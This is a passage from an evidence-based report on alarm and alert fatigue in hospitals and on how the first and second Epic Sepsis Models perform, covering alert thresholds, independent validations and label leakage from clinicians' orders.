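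Rhythm alarms also go off because software misclassifies the signal. Toothbrushing, for example, can produce a trace that looks like a lethal rhythm. Drew and colleagues judged 88.8% of 12,671 rhythm alarms to be false. However, one patient with a weak heart signal accounted for 45% of the alarms, so the figure might have been quite different in another month.

Many true alarms needed no action either. The monitors gave 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, only 12 alarms were for true episodes lasting at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines support drug treatment. There were about 320 other alarms for each one that needed treatment, but all 12 episodes were life-threatening, and few cardiologists would want to miss any of them.

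*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) counts an alarm as non-actionable if it is false, or true but needs no special attention. By that definition, staff needed to act on less than 1% to 26% of alarms in adult intensive care, 20% to 36% on adult wards, 3% to 13% in children's intensive care and 1% on a children's ward. The ranges are wide partly because often only one person judged which alarms mattered, and nobody checked how reliable those judgments were.

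More recent counts look similar. Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, recorded 565,413 alarms from 49 premature babies in a Nairobi newborn unit. The default oxygen limits were 85% and 96%. Staff were supposed to switch off the upper limit for babies who were not receiving extra oxygen, for whom a reading above 96% is a good sign. They did not always do so, and 44.5% of all readings were above 96%.

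### What staff do when alarms keep coming

Nine studies in the systematic review looked at how nurses responded to alarms, but only two tested whether response time depended on how many alarms the nurses had been exposed to. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed care at a children's hospital and had experts review 5,070 alarms. The more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next one, both in intensive care and on the ward. On an adult ward, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues (2013) found that nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. They found no link between response time and exposure to false alarms in particular.

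Bonafide's group followed up in 2017 with more than 500 hours of video of 38 nurses. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, nurses responded faster early in a shift, when they had only one patient, when they had previously responded to an alarm that needed action, and when the alarm was for a lethal rhythm. Nurses with less than a year's experience also responded faster. On average, nurses took twice as long to respond when parents were in the room, perhaps because they expected a parent to call out if something was wrong.

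The slower responses did not endanger any of the 100 children. Bonafide told HealthDay, in *Nurse, What's Taking So Long?*, that the nurses were "doing a great job predicting which alarms were going to be important". This is only modest reassurance, because only about 55 of the roughly 11,000 alarms (0.5%) were actionable. Even if nurses had been slow to respond to all 55, finding no harm would be compatible with a true rate of harm of about 5%.

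Alerts in electronic health records show a similar pattern. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

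Acceptance rates can fall even if clinicians pay just as much attention to reminders. At the study's medians, a clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted 19.4% of them, or about 0.62 per visit. With one more reminder and a 30% lower rate, the clinician would accept 0.57. The number accepted would hardly change, as expected if a visit has room for a fixed amount of preventive care regardless of the number of reminders. The study was also observational, so clinicians who received many reminders may have differed in other ways from those who received few.

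Laboratory experiments can control how reliable the alarms are. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% responded to nearly all of them or nearly none.

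Matching is a poor strategy if a person cannot tell true alarms from false ones, because under the threshold-probability rule, alarms that look identical should all get the same response. However, the students had another task competing for their attention, and nothing as serious as a patient's life depended on their choice.

Hospital staff have more information to act on than the students did. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones, partly because the less severe alarms stopped by themselves if the patient's readings returned to normal. An extra 250 alarms an hour, about the difference between early morning and afternoon, was associated with a delay of roughly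 2 seconds for severe alarms and 52 seconds for the others. Johansson and colleagues could not determine which alarms were true, but staff evidently kept responding quickly to the severe ones.

### Desensitisation, discounting or workload

People use "alarm fatigue" for several processes. One is desensitisation, in which staff stop noticing a sound or pop-up because they have met it so often, whether or not it was usually right. Another is rational discounting, in which staff notice the alert but have learned that it is seldom worth acting on. A third is workload, since a nurse may notice and trust an alarm but be too busy with another patient to respond. These explanations lead to different predictions about how changing an alert would affect the response.

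| Explanation | What weakens the response | Higher threshold: fewer alerts, higher PPV | Silencing period: fewer alerts, same PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desensitisation | Many alerts, true or false | Response recovers, perhaps slowly | Response recovers, perhaps slowly |
| Rational discounting | Few alerts are true | Response improves once staff notice the difference | Little change |
| Workload | Too little time per alert | Response improves as staff gain time | Response improves as staff gain time |

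More nurses would solve a workload problem without any change to the threshold, but they would not make anyone trust an unreliable alert.

The case for a higher threshold also depends on whether staff are equally likely to ignore true and false alerts. If they are, and their response rate matches the PPV, they would reach 57 of the 300 septic patients in the earlier example at threshold A, 48 at B and 30 at C. If they can pick out the alerts that matter, as Bonafide believes his nurses could, a higher threshold would mostly remove alerts that they were already ignoring with little harm. It would then do little to improve their response, and it would still miss the true cases among the alerts it removed.

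The evidence for desensitisation over long periods is weak. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. The fall was probably due to patients who had already been vaccinated elsewhere. However, they cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. New nurses' faster responses are consistent with desensitisation, but also with experienced nurses having learned which alarms to leave.

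Discounting has better support. The students' behaviour is the clearest evidence for it, and the lower acceptance of repeated reminders and nurses' quicker response after an alarm that had needed action also support it. The main evidence against it is that Voepel-Lewis found no effect of false alarms, but that study covered only 710 alarms.

Workload also matters, since nurses with a single patient responded faster. Ancker and colleagues found no effect of the number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year, but an annual total is a crude measure of how rushed the clinician was when a given reminder appeared. Bonafide's 2015 result fits all three explanations, because a patient who sets off many alarms in two hours also gives the nurse more work.

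Hospitals that want a better response should therefore start with changes that make a larger share of alerts true, and expect less from changes that only reduce the number of alerts. How far this applies to risk scores is uncertain. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a critical review, warns against using monitor studies as direct evidence about alerts in health records, because the two differ in urgency, in what staff can see at the bedside and in who controls the settings. A nurse can often check a monitor alarm by looking at the patient, while checking a sepsis alert may take a blood test and an hour's wait.

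### How well researchers measure alarm fatigue

Most research on alarm fatigue does not measure how staff respond to alarms. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue and 27 ways of measuring it. Questionnaires were the most common method. Six studies took direct measurements, such as response times or the number of alarms, and two used laboratory tasks. Some studies found more alarm fatigue among experienced staff and others found less, but these results are hard to interpret because the studies may not have measured the same thing.

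A questionnaire score may also be only weakly related to false alarms. *Evaluating the Construct Validity of the Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire* tested a nine-item scale on two groups of German intensive-care staff (265 and 1,212 people). Scores correlated moderately with self-reported alarm fatigue (0.45 and 0.53) but only weakly with the share of alarms that staff thought were false. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue from the record system's alerts because they were so poor that staff did not rely on them. A ward that had given up on an alert entirely could therefore score as less fatigued than one still trying to keep up with it.

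Some surveys suggest a milder problem than the literature usually assumes. In *Call for Decision Support for Electrocardiographic Alarm Administration*, only 22.6% of 1,019 neonatal intensive-care staff agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust and cause caregivers to turn alarms off inappropriately, and 81% considered the alarms on their unit adequate. However, the first question combines two claims, and agreeing with the second means admitting to unsafe practice. Half of the respondents also said that nuisance alarms disrupt patient care.

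### The record of deaths

In 2010 a monitored patient at a US medical centre had a fatal cardiac arrest after several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death, according to Drew and colleagues.

In 2013, the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, issued a national warning about medical device alarms. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) cites more than 560 alarm-related deaths in a database kept by the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. The Joint Commission's own database held 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012. According to ECRI (2013), a patient-safety organisation, these were 80 deaths, 13 cases of permanent loss of function and 5 cases of extra care or a longer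 stay.

These figures show that people die when alarms fail to bring help, and hospitals are known to under-report such events. The figures are much less useful for setting an alarm limit. "Alarm-related" covers more than alarm fatigue; the Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 50* also lists devices that sound alike and default settings that nobody changed. Also, no one counted the patients who survived because an alarm with the same sensitive limit brought a nurse in time.

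### Wider limits and longer delays

Nurses may change a poor alarm limit themselves if the hospital leaves it in place. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* reports that nurses observed in a children's unit moved alarm limits to very high or low values, or turned the alarm off, to stop the beeping. After such changes, an alarm originally set for high sensitivity can end up detecting no cases.

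Planned changes have cut alarms a great deal. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* includes these four:

| Change | Alarms | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Lower oxygen limit of 85% instead of 90% in a recovery room (randomised trial) | 61% fewer | Low oxygen for over a minute in 6% of patients instead of 2% |
| Wider limits, delays, daily electrode changes and earlier removal of monitors on a children's ward | From 180 to 40 per patient-day | No missed acute deterioration |
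| Wider limits and reclassified alarms on a cardiac unit | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
| Oxygen monitoring for all patients on a ward, with wide limits and delays | 4 per patient-day afterwards | Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges |

The last three are before-and-after studies, each at a single hospital that made several changes at once, so we can't tell which change made the difference. Because deaths are rare, it would take a long time to detect a small rise in a single unit. On the ward in the last row, the fall in rescues may have come from monitoring patients who had not been monitored before.

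The best test of a threshold by itself is the randomised trial *Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia*, in which Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman assigned 320 patients waking from surgery to a 90% limit and 327 to an 85% limit. The 85% limit led to about four more patients per hundred with prolonged low oxygen, presumably because no alarm prompted the nurses while saturation was between 85% and 90%. It also produced 61% fewer alarms, but the result is not evidence against alarm fatigue, because the two groups shared a recovery room and presumably its nurses, so any benefit from a quieter room would have reached both. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to randomise whole units.

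A delay holds back the alarm until the reading has been out of range for a set time. Many alarms end before then, and in the Nairobi unit 87% were over within 30 seconds. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimated from recorded data that lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 88% would remove up to 30% of low-oxygen alarms, a 10-second delay up to 42%, and both together up to 55%. Estimates like these count the alarms that would disappear, but they cannot show which of them had brought a nurse to the bedside, and some alarms are short because someone fixed the problem.

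Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman calculated that a 15-second delay at the 90% limit would have cut alarms about as much as lowering the limit to 85%, but would have detected sudden, severe drops in oxygen later. For most patients the delay still seems better than the lower limit, since a long, moderate drop sets off the alarm 15 seconds later. A second, lower limit with no delay could cover the sudden drops.

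Either change can be made for only some patients. According to *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (2018), between 9% and 25% of patients on hospital wards cause most of the alarms. Adjusting the limits for those patients could reduce the number of alarms on a ward while keeping the standard limits for everyone else. Staff in the Swedish emergency departments told Johansson and colleagues that they saw the need for this but rarely did it.

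## The first Epic Sepsis Model: hospitals choose from a vendor's range

Hospitals began licensing the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2017. Epic recommended a range of alert thresholds and each hospital picked one, often before anyone independent had tested the model. The model's score was much harder to interpret than a heart rate, because it came from a proprietary model trained on other hospitals' patients. Dutta and colleagues date the second version to November 2022, but more than 100 organisations were still running the first in August 2025.

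The first version is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, which is the same at every hospital, then adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 100. During training, the penalty discourages large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

Epic trained the model on 405,000 encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. A patient counted as septic if the encounter had a billing code for sepsis, according to *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023). Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, said in an interview that the company had studied hundreds of variables and kept 50 (Siwicki, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*). The 50 include laboratory results, vital signs, earlier hospital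 visits and medication orders. Those orders include antibiotics, so the score can rise because a doctor already suspects an infection.

### How hospitals picked a number

Epic recommended alerting at a score between 5 and 8. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), which had a co-author who worked for Epic, describes the score as the model's estimate of the probability of sepsis. If the score is read as a percentage probability, a threshold of 5 corresponds to a cost ratio of 19 and a threshold of 8 to a ratio of 11.5. A hospital that trusted the score could have chosen its threshold by deciding on a cost ratio.

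The hospital operations committee at the University of Michigan chose a threshold of 6 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). Two emergency departments in Houston also used 6, which *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) attributes to Epic's recommendation. One of the five North Carolina hospitals that Schertz and colleagues studied alerted at 10, above Epic's range.

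Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023) report in *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* that Prisma Health, in Greenville, South Carolina, first ran the model in the background and then chose a threshold of 5 by analysing the ROC curve. Hospitals often do this by maximising the Youden index. If Prisma did so, its sepsis rate of 10.2% implies that it treated a missed case as about 9 times as bad as a false alarm. Reading a score of 5 as a 5% probability of sepsis would imply a ratio of 19.

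Saint Louis University Hospital used two thresholds, 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards. Its previous alert relied on the SIRS criteria, a short list of signs such as fever and a fast pulse, and nearly every patient who came in set it off. The new alert was a pop-up that prompted the clinician to open a set of sepsis orders or give a reason not to, such as treatment already being under way (Aquino, 2019). In the first months, staff responded to perhaps 50 to 60% of alerts within half an hour. According to Epic's figures, the PPV was 16% at a threshold of 4 and 50% at 40, so a hospital anywhere in the recommended range could expect most of its alerts to be false.

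### The Michigan validation

Researchers at the University of Michigan published the best-known independent test of the model in 2021. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at the university's health system. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the health system had licensed the model, and Epic described it to customers as highly accurate, but nobody independent had checked it.

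The researchers examined 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by federal surveillance criteria, or by a billing code plus signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported at least 0.76 in its information sheet. The results at the threshold of 6 were as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
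|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations and found 33% of the sepsis cases. Its PPV was 12%, or about seven false alerts for each true one. These figures count each hospitalisation once. If staff had re-examined a patient every time the score passed 6, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours.

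The researchers also checked whether clinicians would have learned anything from the true alerts. They counted antibiotics as timely if given before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. Of the 843 septic patients whom the model flagged, 660 had timely antibiotics anyway. That leaves 183 whom an alert might have helped, and staff would have had to look at about 38 flagged patients to find each one. Alerting at 6 is therefore worthwhile only if a late-treated case is worse than 37 alerts that achieve nothing. If a score of 6 is read as a 6% probability, the implied ratio is about 16 to 1.

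The model also did badly among the patients who most needed an alert. Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the 1,709 septic patients the model missed, so about 684 had neither an alert nor prompt treatment. Adding the 183 patients the model did flag gives roughly 867 septic patients whose antibiotics were late or never came. The model flagged 21% of this group, compared with 17% of patients without sepsis.

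The figure of 183 is only a rough measure of what the alerts could have achieved. Some of those alerts may have come minutes before onset, too late to change much, and some doctors may have had good reason to wait. But an alert could have helped some of the 660, for instance by bringing antibiotics forward from the third hour to the first.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that hospitals do before going live. It argued that they had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", and that doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been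 missed.

Epic was right that the threshold should depend on who receives the alert. A false alert does less harm when it goes to a team whose job is to check such patients than when it interrupts a doctor busy with other work. But a threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan's committee had chosen it for real alerts. The model already missed two thirds of cases at that threshold, and a higher one would have reduced false alerts but missed more cases. Changing the threshold also could not have improved the AUROC.

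The two sides also disagreed about how to define sepsis. Singh objected to Epic's use of billing codes, since hospitals and departments bill differently. Epic had also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or tests. A model trained this way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it, so it helps little with the cases they overlook. Even so, the Michigan team accepted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong under Epic's own definition.

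Results based on billing codes look better. Bennett and colleagues used them at five Colorado hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.73. At a threshold of 5, sensitivity was 66% and PPV was 44%. In their study, 18% of hospitalisations had a sepsis code, compared with 7% that met the sepsis definition in the Michigan study. At Michigan's sepsis rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the Colorado PPV would have been about 21%. So most of the gap in PPV comes from the higher share of patients counted as septic in Colorado.

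### The same threshold at other hospitals

The Houston emergency departments switched on the first version in December 2022, a month after Epic released its replacement. Ostermayer and colleagues analysed 145,885 encounters in 2023. Alerts appeared in 4.9% of them, compared with 18% at Michigan. Many emergency patients have minor problems and go home, and the Houston pop-up appeared only if a clinician opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6.

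Sensitivity was 14.7% and PPV 7.6% for sepsis that began within six hours after the alert. The model alerted for 2,253 septic patients, but sepsis began within that window in only 550. Both figures come from a calculation that, oddly, treats the other 1,703 as patients without sepsis, which counts their alerts as false alarms and leaves them out of the sepsis cases. When all 5,433 septic patients are included, sensitivity falls to 10%. If an alert at any time during the stay counts, sensitivity is 41.5% and PPV is 31.4%.

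That second pair of figures is too favorable, because half of the 2,253 alerts appeared after sepsis had begun and the median lead time was zero. The paper also reports that the other half came within six hours before onset. That would be 1,126 patients, which conflicts with the count of 550. Under either count, the alert preceded sepsis in only a minority of cases.

A threshold of 6 produced very different operating points in three health systems:

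| Where | Which alerts or scores counted | Share with sepsis | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, inpatients | Before onset | 7% | 33% | 12% |
| Houston, emergency patients | Any time in the stay | 3.7% | 41.5% | 31.4% |
| North Carolina, inpatients | Any time in the stay | 2.7% | 92% | about 6% |

The last row comes from Schertz and colleagues, who studied 60,507 admissions and used a different definition of sepsis. A hospital that read only the sensitivity they reported or only the Houston PPV would have expected a much better alert than either site had.

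Lyons and colleagues (2023) compared nine hospitals in the same network and found that the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises one explanation, which is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very ill patient's other problems. Lyons and colleagues suggest that the model may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. But sepsis may also be rarer at such a hospital, so a larger share of its alerts could be false even if the model ranks patients better there.

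An operating point can also shift within weeks at one hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the patients who scored 6 or more as COVID-19 arrived, allowing one alert per patient per day. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first case to 21% three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634.

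Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed healthier patients from the wards and raised the percentage. The cancellations can't explain why the total number of alerts also rose. Nobody had changed the threshold or the model, so the new patients must have scored higher than those they replaced. The study did not measure accuracy, and many of these patients were certainly in danger. Still, nurses at Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

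### Scores that rise after a doctor has acted

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order enters the health record, and at 12.15 the patient's score passes 6. At one o'clock the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. A standard evaluation counts this as a correct alert with 45 minutes of lead time, although the doctor already suspected sepsis before the alert. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer has got into the model's inputs.

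Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered at Michigan. In 77,582 hospitalisations between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis, they looked for the first sign that clinicians had suspected it. They counted as signs any orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used to judge how severe sepsis is). They then calculated the model's accuracy three times at the threshold of 6, each time discarding more of the later scores.

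| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The PPV in the last row is about what a hospital would get by flagging patients at random. The table also helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations. Kamran and colleagues got AUROCs spanning that whole range from one model at one hospital, just by changing which scores they included.

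In 84.8% of the septic hospitalisations, clinicians had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the criteria were met. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before that point. A program that only reported antibiotic orders would therefore have appeared to give early warning of sepsis.

The AUROC of 0.47 probably makes the model look a little worse than it was. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, and half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, so many of them had far longer to reach a high score by chance. In the Berlin intensive-care data, correcting a similar mismatch raised the AUROC by 0.08. The same increase here would give 0.55, which is still close to chance. Cutting off the scores early also leaves the model with less data, as the researchers acknowledge,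 but an early warning has to work with limited data.

Clinicians' orders are poor inputs for an alert to the doctor who placed them, though they can be reasonable inputs for other purposes, such as finding septic patients for an audit or predicting which of them will need intensive care.

### Would a higher threshold have helped?

Schertz and colleagues report sensitivity and specificity for every threshold from 5 to 10, using scores from the whole hospital stay. These figures can be used to test Epic's suggestion of a higher threshold. The last column below is calculated from them and the number of patients with and without sepsis.

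| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 53% | 17.5 |
| 6 | 92% | 62% | 14.6 |
| 8 | 85% | 73% | 11.2 |
| 10 | 78% | 81% | 8.6 |

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 8 adds about 40 false alerts for each additional case found, and lowering it from 8 to 5 adds about 70. These ratios are several times higher than the 11.5 to 19 false alerts per case that Epic's recommended range implies if the score is a probability. A hospital that considered a missed case as bad as 15 or 20 false alerts should have set its threshold above that range.

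These true alerts include many for patients whom doctors were already treating. Schertz and colleagues therefore also checked whether the score reached the threshold at least 15 minutes before the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture, so that the order itself could not affect the score. At a threshold of 8, it did so in only 19.7% of sepsis cases not caused by COVID-19. It reached the threshold later in 65.5% and never in 14.8%. Bennett and colleagues had found a similar delay in Colorado, where the score reached 5 a median of seven hours after the first lactate test. The model didn't run in the emergency departments there, which may explain some of the delay.

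Raising the threshold from 8 to 10 reduced the share of sepsis cases flagged before clinicians acted from 19.7% to 12.9%, a drop of about a third. It also removed about 30% of the false alerts. At 8, there were about 61 false alerts for each patient flagged before clinicians acted, and at 10 there were about 65. The higher threshold would have interrupted staff less often, but a given alert would have been no more likely to identify a patient they had not already acted on.

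The old SIRS criteria did about equally well on this measure. They flagged 58% of patients without sepsis but identified 43.3% of sepsis cases before clinicians did, which is again about 60 false alerts for each early catch. In Epic's own analysis, its model had found about 10% more septic patients than SIRS while alerting for 27% fewer patients. The comparison at these hospitals may make SIRS look better than it is, because four of the five had a SIRS alert running in the emergency department, and some doctors may have ordered antibiotics in response to it.

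### A randomised study with pharmacists

The case for the model rests mainly on a randomised study at MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system that treats many patients with few other options. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues assigned emergency patients to standard care or to care with a sepsis flag in the health record and an automatic message to a pharmacist. Among 598 patients with sepsis, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and 3.0 hours without it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients in the flag group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for standard care.

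Tarabichi told Case Western Reserve University that other recent studies had assessed the score "in isolation", which was not how hospitals would use it. That is a fair criticism of the Michigan study, which could only estimate how clinicians would have responded to the alerts, rather than measure their responses as a randomised comparison does.

The results are still modest. Hospital Healthcare reports that neither length of stay nor hospital mortality (p = 0.086) differed significantly between the groups. MetroHealth ended the study early and turned the flag on for everyone because it seemed to work, and studies that stop early for this reason tend to overestimate the benefit. The main comparison covers only patients who had sepsis, so it leaves out any burden that false flags placed on pharmacists and on patients who received unnecessary antibiotics, although Siwicki reports no increase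 in harmful interventions such as antibiotic overdoses.

Epic has also cited the study at Prisma Health. Cull and colleagues looked at patients who scored 5 or more and had not yet received suitable antibiotics. Before the alerts went live, 24.3% of them died in hospital, and afterwards 15.9% did, which is about one fewer death for every 12 patients. After adjustment, the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower. In the Michigan data on 67 hospitals, timely antibiotics were associated with one fewer death for every 48 patients, so faster antibiotics alone are unlikely to explain the whole fall at Prisma Health. Other changes in sepsis care, or in which patients the hospital admitted, could account for some of it, and Cull and colleagues call the study hypothesis-generating.

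MetroHealth's result is compatible with those of Kamran and colleagues, who evaluated the model only up to the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, often a blood test. The patient still had to wait for the antibiotic after that, and an alert that gave the doctor no new information could shorten the wait by bringing in a pharmacist. Taj and colleagues likewise conclude from nine studies of deployed systems that the benefit seems to depend as much on how hospitals route and act on alerts as on how well the model ranks patients.

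A good response can therefore make up for some of a weak model's faults by reducing the work each false alert creates. If a pharmacist needed five minutes to check a flagged patient (an invented figure), Michigan's 38 checks for each late-treated case would take just over three hours. If a doctor needed 20 minutes per check, they would take nearly 13 hours. The pharmacist's shorter checks would justify a lower threshold, and this part of Epic's argument about different users is sound.

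No response pathway can help a patient whom the model never flags, and at Michigan the model didn't flag two thirds of septic patients before onset. The MetroHealth study compared the flag and the pharmacist together against standard care, so we also can't tell how much of the gain came from the model. Messaging the pharmacist each time a doctor ordered a blood culture might have saved the same 42 minutes.

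## The second Epic Sepsis Model: better discrimination, still many false alerts

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It ranks patients by sepsis risk much better than the first, but most of its alerts are still false. The new version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. The trees can weigh an input differently depending on the others, whereas the first version gave every input a fixed weight. For example, a fast pulse might raise the score more in a patient whose white-cell count is also high.

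Epic also changed the new model's training label from billing codes to Sepsis-3 criteria. The company sets the model's structure and inputs, and a hospital can train it on its own records. Dutta and colleagues report that Mass General Brigham did this with about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025.

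### Results at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested the model at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, six Emory hospitals in Georgia, and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four health systems had tuned it on their own data. They kept the old model running in the background after switching their alerts to the new one, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. For each site, the researchers found the threshold that would have flagged 60% of sepsis cases before onset.

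| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alert rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

At the same sensitivity, the first version had a PPV of 7% to 14%, or 6 to 13 false alerts for each true one, compared with 3 to 7 for the second version. A hospital that switched could therefore expect roughly half as many false alerts for the same number of cases found. There would still be many false alerts. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 would have flagged about 51 patients a day during the four-month study, and about 7 of those would have developed sepsis.

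Epic's own tests of the second version produced AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results were close to the company's. Dutta and colleagues found similar results at Mass General Brigham, with an AUROC of 0.89 and a PPV of 20% at 60% sensitivity. They also cite an earlier study by Currey and Tarabichi (2025) in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital, which found an AUROC of 0.90 for the second version and 0.77 for the first. That study probably doesn't independently confirm the four-system validation, because both researchers also worked on the validation, which included MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital.

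Much of the difference between sites may come from where sepsis begins. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, as did 60% at MetroHealth, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon. Dutta and colleagues found that the model's AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Ranking patients is easier in the emergency department, which also sees people with minor problems, than in intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal readings.

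### Does the model warn clinicians before they act?

The first version's AUROC at Michigan had fallen to 0.47 when Kamran and colleagues kept only the scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis. Wong and colleagues checked the second version similarly, treating the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as the sign of suspicion. The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. True alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, although about a quarter of those in Oregon gave no lead time.

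This large improvement is the best reason to prefer the second version. Some leakage is still possible because the model's inputs include medicines that staff have already given.

Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss of accuracy when they used only scores from before treatment, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. They set the onset of Sepsis-3 at the time of the culture or antibiotics, so removing scores issued after the first order for either one removes very little. The onset time does not depend on lactate tests, and when they used only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This analysis may have covered a sicker group of patients, which could explain part of that fall and would also explain why the model's average precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38.

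### Sepsis in the first hour

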